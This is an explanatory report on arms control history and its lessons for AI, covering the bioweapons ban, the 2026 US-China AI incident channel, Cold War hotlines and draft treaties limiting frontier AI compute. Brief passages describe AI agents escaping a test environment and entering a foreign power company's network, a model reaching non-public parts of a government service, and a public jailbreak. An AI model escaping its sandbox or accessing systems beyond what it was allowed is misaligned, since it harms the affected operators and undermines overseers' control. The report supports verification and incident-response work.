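In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the real cause and said so the next year, but it had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

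That year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The US government says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The Soviet Union would probably have developed biological weapons even without the convention, since it had been working on them for decades. The ban may even have made the programme more attractive, because the Americans had stopped and the Soviet Union could hope to get ahead. But some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. With inspections, each side might have learned the truth about the other. The ban did at least force the Soviet Union to hide its weapons, so it could not openly use them to threaten or deter anyone.

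### Why countries refuse inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an arms control agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that a country won't try it. But it must not reveal so much else that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. When deterring cheating takes more monitoring than a country can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one.

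In their model, a country that secretly tries to build a weapon has a probability λ of succeeding in a given period, and everyone then finds out. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. Ignoring the discount for future gains and losses, the country will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ *T*

where *S* is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance and *T* is the expected gain from cheating, after costs.

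Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 10%, *S* is 100 and *T* is 40. If spies and satellites would detect 20% of attempts, the chance of exposure is 28%. Cheating then has an expected loss of 28 and a gain of 40, so the country will cheat. The detection rate would have to rise to a third to deter it. If the country can't safely accept inspections that detect more than 30% of attempts, the deal fails.

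Coe and Vaynman find this conflict over inspection in efforts to disarm Iraq after 1991, in arms talks between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that doesn't mean the conflict caused all of it. They also chose the cases themselves, so the conflict may matter less elsewhere.

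The theory fits the space ban well. Both sides had secrets to protect, so they monitored each other with their own equipment instead of inspections. This was good enough in the 1960s because neither had much reason to cheat.

Biological weapons are close to the worst case in the model. A small team can make them quickly in a building that looks like any other laboratory, so outsiders are unlikely to notice. Thorough inspections could reveal drug companies' secrets or the weaknesses in a country's defences against disease. On this theory, governments with a strong reason to cheat should not have been able to agree on an effective ban, and in fact they did not. The United States was willing to sign the text they agreed on because it had already decided to give up the weapons, and the Soviet Union was willing because nobody would check whether it complied.

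### Trying to add inspections later

In 1995, with the Cold War over and the Soviet programme exposed, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them, and allowed a new organisation to investigate suspected violations.

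The United States rejected the draft that July. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats but would expose companies' secrets and American work on biological defence. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the protocol offered both too little transparency and too little security. The American government did have secrets to protect. In September the press revealed that the government had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had copied a Soviet germ bomb for testing.

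Weeks later somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The attack was a focusing event for biological weapons, and a detailed draft was ready. But in December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting broke up without agreement. An inspection system aimed at governments might not have prevented the attack, which the FBI later blamed on a scientist at an American defence laboratory. Even so, the draft achieved nothing because the United States, the most powerful member, had already decided against it.

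The Biological Weapons Convention got a support unit with three staff in 2006, and in 2022 members agreed to add a fourth. By comparison, the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff and has verified the destruction of every stockpile its members declared. Governments finished that treaty only in 1992, two decades after they had split biological weapons off into a separate treaty.

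The chemical weapons treaty took longer to negotiate and includes inspections, which countries are still trying to add to the biological weapons treaty. This is a serious argument for waiting. But chemical weapons are easier to inspect, since armies need them by the tonne, and the end of the Cold War made governments more willing to let inspectors in. Thousands of people also died during the wait, when Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s.

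Members of the Biological Weapons Convention took up verification again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that several delegations at the group's August 2026 meeting objected in the formal session to wording they had already accepted in private. The chairman told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. Delegates also had to work out whether earlier conferences had used "biannually" to mean twice a year or every two years.

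By the end of the week, members had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, according to the support unit. The text would create one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation. For verification, however, it would set up another working group, and in August members still disagreed about whether that group could discuss legally binding measures. So even if the talks succeed, the convention will not have inspectors soon.

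The working group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report, which makes the treaty harder to repair. Russia and Iran had raised objections at earlier sessions, and in August the United States opposed letting bodies such as the EU contribute to a fund for cooperation. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can't outvote a reluctant country even on the duties of an advisory body, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol can do so to tighten a limit.

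The group's last planned session opened on 7 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The group is due to send its results to a review conference in 2027, and the one after that is in 2032. In August the Italian ambassador, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

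### Whether anyone wanted the weapons

Perhaps early bans succeed only where no country badly wants the weapon. Coe and Vaynman leave such cases out of their model, because a country that would not arm anyway doesn't need an agreement to stop it.

Low demand for the weapons explains much of what happened with these two treaties. The superpowers gave up orbital bombs they had little use for, and Nixon gave up germ weapons his officials thought inferior to nuclear ones. The Soviet Union wanted germ weapons and built them in spite of the ban. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not ratified it, did the same in the 1980s.

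Governments have also given up weapons they wanted, so low demand doesn't fully explain these treaties. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than 2,600 missiles, many of them recently deployed, and relied on detailed inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, governments can agree to give up even a very tempting weapon if inspections reveal nothing else of military value. Demand therefore matters most for treaties without inspections, such as those on outer space and biological weapons.

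A ban can also reduce demand. Once an army closes its germ laboratories, its specialists find other work and nobody inside the government argues for their budget. A later leader who wanted the weapons would have to start again in secret and risk a scandal. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the weapons' poor military record would have put off many governments anyway. Without the convention, a few more governments would probably have kept small programmes, if only because their rivals had them openly.

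Suspicions about Sputnik-S suggest that demand for a banned weapon can also rise long after a treaty takes effect. A ban without inspections may last for decades while it is easy to keep, but the lack of inspections matters once a country has a reason to break the ban, and by then that country can block efforts to add them.

The leading governments badly want frontier AI, so an early ban on developing it, without inspections, would probably work no better than the ban on biological weapons did in the Soviet Union. A ban would have a better chance if it covered something that neither Washington nor Beijing wants, such as releasing models that help amateurs make biological weapons. Defining the ban by purpose would help it survive changes in the technology. Governments could also agree in the original treaty, before any of them has something to hide, that a large majority may add inspections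 later.

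## The US-China channel for AI incidents

Neither the United States nor China wants to mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, before any such incident had caused a crisis between them. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working.

### What the two governments agreed

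During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security in September, days before Xi's return visit to Washington.

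Each government published its own version of the result. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) came out late on 25 September, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) followed the next day.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
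| Status of the talks | Established | Agreed to establish |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The US and Chinese texts are almost the same in substance. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Both texts refer to the *next* exchange because officials had already held a first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

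Neither text requires a government to send a warning. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also insisted that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### What came of the November exchange

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side, said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

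Xi and Trump met on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China confirms it, this agreement would extend the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

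Neither account mentions a dialogue session, an exchange of testing methods or the channel. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The practical details were also missing. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either government should do after an alert. Bessent had said only that each side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving "its" models. It is unclear whether that covers a model like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country used it to attack an American bank, Beijing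 might reasonably say the incident had nothing to do with China.

Another weakness is that the dialogue is part of the trade talks. This gives AI the attention of powerful officials, but the same officials are fighting over tariffs and chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue could stop too.

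### The Moscow-Washington hotline

The usual model for such a channel is the line the United States and the Soviet Union opened after the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter suggesting a way out. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encrypt and transmit it, and the whole letter took almost 12 hours to reach Washington. By the time Kennedy's advisers had settled on a reply, Khrushchev had made a tougher demand over the radio. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his own coded reports by commercial telegram, which a bicycle messenger collected.

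A few people, including the economist Thomas Schelling, had called for a direct line between Washington and Moscow before the Cuban missile crisis. The US and Soviet governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It was quick to set up because it required no inspections and neither side had to give up weapons.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some have compared the new AI channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The Moscow line carried text, which gave translators time to work and left a record. Each leader wrote in his own language. The messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Operators encrypted them with tapes of random characters made for the purpose, so neither country had to reveal its own secret codes.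 They also sent test messages every hour so that a broken line would be noticed quickly.

Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to help, and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying towards the war. Without it, Soviet commanders would have had to guess the reason, and would have been more likely to get it wrong.

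The hotline also carried messages during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. It was less useful when one side had already decided what to do. In December 1979, just after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan and killed the head of its government, President Carter protested, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had asked for troops.

### From a line to a routine

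The 1963 agreement provided a line but didn't require anyone to use it. In September 1971 the two countries added an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. They also agreed to warn each other if their radar picked up unidentified objects or something interfered with their warning systems. The agreement covered events that neither side yet understood, whereas the later convention on civil nuclear accidents left governments to judge whether a release was significant abroad.

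In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following year in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. Staff work around the clock and exchange messages in fixed formats. Most messages are routine, such as notices of missile tests. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Routine messages keep the staff in practice, and because they are common, a new message isn't alarming in itself.

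The closest precedent for AI is less encouraging. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents as well. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. By then most of the known hacking and leaking had happened, and Russia denied responsibility. The link delivered the warning, but it couldn't resolve the dispute over who was responsible.

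### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China agreed to set up a crisis line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the couple of times Americans had used a hotline to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

On 1 April 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours nobody would take the embassy's calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

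The two defence ministries already had a dedicated link on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The link did not help, because China refused to talk. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

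China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume military contacts.

Other calls have gone through. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. American intelligence had suggested that Chinese leaders feared it might. Neither call, though, followed a collision or a shooting for which one side wanted an apology.

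The silences have several plausible explanations. Chinese officers may be unable to speak until the political leadership has decided what happened. A leader who answers too soon may also seem to accept the American version of events. Silence can also be useful to Beijing, which sees the danger as coming from American ships and aircraft operating near China. A reliable way to calm things down after an accident would make those operations less risky for the United States, whereas American commanders who can't be sure that anyone will answer may be more careful. American officials, by contrast, generally think a hotline makes everyone safer.

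These explanations call for different solutions. China could overcome slow decision-making by authorising a duty officer in advance to acknowledge messages and pass on technical facts, but that would not help if China were deliberately refusing to answer.

Silence is probably less useful in an AI accident. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American hospital, Beijing would have a strong reason to say quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But it might first want to hide the company's mistake, or wait to see whether the Americans could trace the agents.

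### What a working channel needs

The governments would have to make at least five decisions before the channel could do its job.

1. They need a definition of an incident that doesn't depend on proof of harm. It could cover any AI system that has entered the other country's essential services without permission, or that its operator can no longer control and that might do so. A definition that included every stray web form would produce too many alerts.
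2. They need a time limit. A government could have two hours from learning of an incident to send a first notice, even if it left most of the details blank.
3. Each side needs technical staff who can talk directly to each other. At talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, a mismatch described in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.
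4. They need regular tests and joint drills, including some at night and some when relations are bad.
5. They need to agree what they can keep secret. A warning should contain whatever the other side needs to protect itself, such as the network addresses an agent is using, but not the model's weights or details of how the company trained it.

A deadline for the two governments to notify each other is useful only if companies report to their own governments first. China's one-hour reporting deadline for critical infrastructure would help, but the American demand for immediate reports has no stated penalty for noncompliance.

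### A hypothetical break-in

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. At 14:00 on a Tuesday in February 2027, its security team discovers that some agents have left the test environment and entered the office network of a Chinese power company. It is 03:00 on Wednesday in Beijing. The company stops most of the agents, but a few are running on rented servers that it can't immediately shut down.

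Something similar has already happened to a friendly government. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system, EconoTimes reports. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China would have to consider that possibility if a similar incident happened there.

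With only a bare line, officials in Washington might spend Tuesday afternoon debating whether to use it, because the break-in has hurt nobody and caused no blackout, so it isn't obviously a threat to national security. Under the broader definition, they would know that the break-in counted. If the company told the government at 15:00, the first notice would be due by 17:00.

Suppose the power company notices the intruders at 16:00 Washington time. Its report to Chinese regulators would also be due by 17:00, so the American explanation would arrive before officials in Beijing had settled on their own. Technical staff could then use the network addresses in the notice to block the remaining agents. If the two sides had held a drill at that hour, the duty officer in Beijing would know whom to wake and would have permission to acknowledge the message.

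Secrecy would be harder to deal with. The agents may have got in through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. China would need to know about the flaw to protect its other power companies, but American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep it secret for their own use. Chinese officials might not want to reveal which systems the agents had reached.

China would also have to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so it would be more convincing if it included something China could check, such as a time by which the remaining agents would stop.

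A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose that Chinese officials initially think there is a 50% chance that the attack is deliberate. They believe the agents would stop on time in 80% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks. If the agents do stop on time, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

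This resembles the duty in the 1971 agreement to make a stray nuclear weapon harmless. But a company may not be able to stop an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. If the agents were still active after the promised time, China would become more suspicious.

### Whether the channel is worth having

Supporters think small, routine contacts can grow into something more useful. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular communication before an emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation could begin with limited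 technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he also warned, according to EconoTimes, that distrust could hinder it.

The main criticism is that the governments have announced a channel without deciding how to use it. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points to Cold War hotlines as useful examples. But he argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for sending an alert or understanding of how to respond to one, so either could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

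Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubts that the United States and China can go much further. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, she told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but both also value AI as a way to compete, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These are stronger objections to a treaty limiting AI development than to a warning system. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline through decades of arms racing, and it didn't require either country to slow its buildup.

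A warning system is also cheap, so it would be worth having even if it helped only once. The greater risk is that the governments will rely on it before it is ready. If Washington expects Beijing to report accidents and hears nothing during an attack, American officials may take the silence as a sign that the attack is deliberate, when in fact nobody in Beijing had permission to reply. To reduce that risk, the two governments could start sending test messages now, while they are still negotiating what counts as an incident.

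## Draft AI treaties and the UN talks

A warning channel leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. Limiting frontier AI would take a much longer agreement, most of which could be written before any government is ready to sign. The drafters would have to decide how much detail to include, because a vague text would save little time in an emergency and a precise one might be out of date by then.

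### Ways to agree in advance

States can start with a framework convention and add protocols later, as they did for ozone. This approach suits problems that develop over years, because states have to negotiate, and usually ratify, each protocol separately.

Officials can keep a draft AI treaty ready until it has political support. The draft binds nobody in the meantime, so they can work through awkward details without conceding anything.

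A treaty can contain a trigger. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches. The limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose without another conference. This trigger was easy to apply because everyone could see whether Japan had agreed.

Finally, drafters can divide a treaty into modules that states adopt separately. The 1980 convention on inhumane weapons has protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries, and a state can join by accepting any two. In 1995 members added a protocol against blinding lasers, before armies were using them widely.

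Chatham House thinks an off-the-shelf treaty has to meet three requirements:

1. States have already agreed on its core, including its scope, main obligations and wording, how they would carry it out and, in general terms, how they would deal with violations.
2. The text is modular and easy to amend, so that governments can fit it to the crisis that occurs.
3. Those who carry it out are ready to use existing enforcement bodies, even if they also create new ones.

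It also suggests agreeing on "red lines" that would trigger specific procedures. For example, evidence that somebody had used AI to design a biological weapon could oblige states to share what they knew about the threat. Some of this needs no treaty, since the Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to cover a financial shock involving AI.

Getting states to agree on a treaty's main obligations is by far the hardest requirement. A few experts can write a treaty in months, but most of the negotiating is about getting states to accept those obligations.

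### The most detailed draft

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of 15 articles with a commentary. The leaders of this American institute believe that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

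Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of computing operations used in training. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only approved methods. Runs below 10²² operations would need no permission.

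The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the EU AI Act's strictest duties. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded this limit, including DeepSeek's R1.

The draft also covers chips. Within 120 days, countries would have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it was. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long so few chips would take to train a model. Together they can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so reaching the level at which monitoring begins would take

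10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or about 7 days

Reaching the banned level would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore train a small model without permission but would struggle to train a prohibited one.

The commentary cites precedents for each part of the agreement.

| Subject | What the draft requires | Precedents cited |
|---|---|---|
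| Training | Limits on computing operations | A 1974 cap of 150 kilotons on American and Soviet underground nuclear tests; the warship limits of 1922 |
| Existing chips | A register, updated every 90 days | Lists of warships in 1922; American and Soviet exchanges of missile sites from 1991 |
| New chips | Tracking from the factory to the data centre | Thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories under a 1987 treaty |
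| Use of chips | Inspectors, cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work | The IAEA's cameras and seals; resident inspectors at American nuclear plants |
| Suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Research | Controls or bans on work that makes powerful AI cheaper to train or chips more efficient | The American nuclear secrecy law of 1946; scientists' voluntary limits on genetic engineering in 1975 |
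| Violations | Sanctions first, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | The Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites |

There is a precedent even for inspections in Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States.

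As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a precedent shows that states can do something but doesn't show that it will work. Some of their precedents also support the draft less than they appear to. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft requires consensus on a council that would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Baruch tried to remove this kind of veto in 1946. Both countries would have inspectors at declared sites and could use their own spies and satellites, but surprise inspections matter most at undeclared sites.

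The research controls are the most troubling part. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think this treaty would fail without them. Better methods have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, 16 hidden chips could match the result of a 2025 run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month instead of two years. To enforce the controls, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. This may be practical, since the leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. But it would give governments lists of scientists to watch, and a repressive government could easily misuse them. American courts have also never settled whether the nuclear secrecy law violates free speech. A 1979 case against a magazine might have decided the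 question, but the government dropped it.

The draft is better at keeping its numbers current. The head of a new technical body could change a limit immediately if delay were dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Those two countries could also amend the treaty for every other member, which would be fast but would give other countries a good reason not to join. The draft has no article on entry into force, so it doesn't specify which countries must ratify it first.

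This draft does not yet meet Chatham House's standard for an off-the-shelf treaty, because no government has accepted its core and it relies heavily on a new organisation. Scher and colleagues expect that in practice separate agreements would cover different parts of it, but the parts depend on one another, since nobody could enforce a training limit without knowing where the chips were. They admit that the political will does not exist and describe a gradual route that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, chip tracking and research on verification. The two governments would later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

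### How an agreement would end

The draft has no expiry date and does not specify exactly what must happen before governments lift the limits. Finke (2026) addresses that question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit training computation, but that a few countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI.

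Finke compared eight treaty regimes on arms and the environment. None set out conditions for deciding that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit clauses mainly cover members that want to leave early.

The paper judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit on four grounds:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real danger
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that it has been met
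- **Sovereignty:** how much freedom states keep
- **Precedent:** whether earlier treaties have used it successfully

A fixed end date for a treaty's limits is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer when the date arrives. Companies could also spend the last year preparing to race. Progress in safety would be a more accurate condition, but it is hard to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

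Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The idea is adapted from the 1985 ozone convention, whose negotiators began with research and added limits later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would start with limits and decide later when to relax them.

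Under Finke's terms, a member could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. That is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members would have some time to respond if an outsider started building one. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice and make the departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters, which would make their treaty harder to leave but also harder for countries to accept.

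The five-year term favors any country that wants the limits to end, since it could reject every proposed condition and wait. An automatic extension would remove that advantage, but governments that feared a permanent limit might then refuse to sign.

### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The last column of this table uses the speed from the earlier calculation, on the assumption that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones.

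| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Probably difficult | 4 months |

A thousand chips would have cost about $30 million in 2025, which any rich government could afford. Inspectors might never find the chips, which could exceed the draft's limit in under two weeks. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be much easier to police, because the same chips would need more than three years to reach it. But that limit would allow far more powerful models, so negotiators would have to choose between a stricter limit and one they could verify.

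*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly concludes that cheats would use small secret clusters, because other countries in an agreement would very likely know about the large ones. Cheats could also develop better algorithms on these small clusters, out of the inspectors' sight.

Countries could check the location of declared chips in several ways. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes site visits as established but invasive. A newer, less invasive method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted computer nearby. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore answers a computer there within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 300 km, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. An owner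 could delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another machine could answer for it.

American officials could use these methods now to enforce export controls, which would show how well the methods work before a treaty depended on them. But China may distrust a system that the United States developed to keep chips out of China.

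Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a data centre. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters the data. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matched the recorded fingerprints. This would let them detect undeclared work without keeping copies of all the data, but only in data centres they already knew about.

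Chips could eventually report their own use, but engineers would first have to make them very hard to tamper with. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that this would take two to five years, with weaker versions possible within months. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. Governments could fund this engineering now, whatever they think of a treaty.

Inspectors would find it hardest to check how people use existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought such models were not obviously good enough to speed up AI research much, so their draft focuses on training. By November 2026, METR was tentatively attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. A treaty that limited only training would now still let people use existing models to help design better ones.

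### The official talks

Official multilateral talks on AI are much less ambitious than these drafts. The United Nations has created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel that can only advise governments. Both presented their first results in Geneva in July 2026. Forty independent experts wrote the panel's report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

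More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the UN dialogue on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly had set it up by consensus as a place to talk, with no power to make binding rules. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found that governments disagreed about whether to base AI rules on human rights and said little about which forum should deal with threats to peace and security. They agreed most about giving every country access to AI. The next session is in New York in May 2027. Chatham House thinks these meetings could let governments discuss draft agreements informally, which would be more useful for emergencies than another general declaration.

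The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty that can bind states, the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from the organisation's member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but doesn't count towards the three because it is not a member state. When Albania signed a month later, the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe. Canada and Japan have also signed, but the Dutch government's treaty database lists no ratification by either (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

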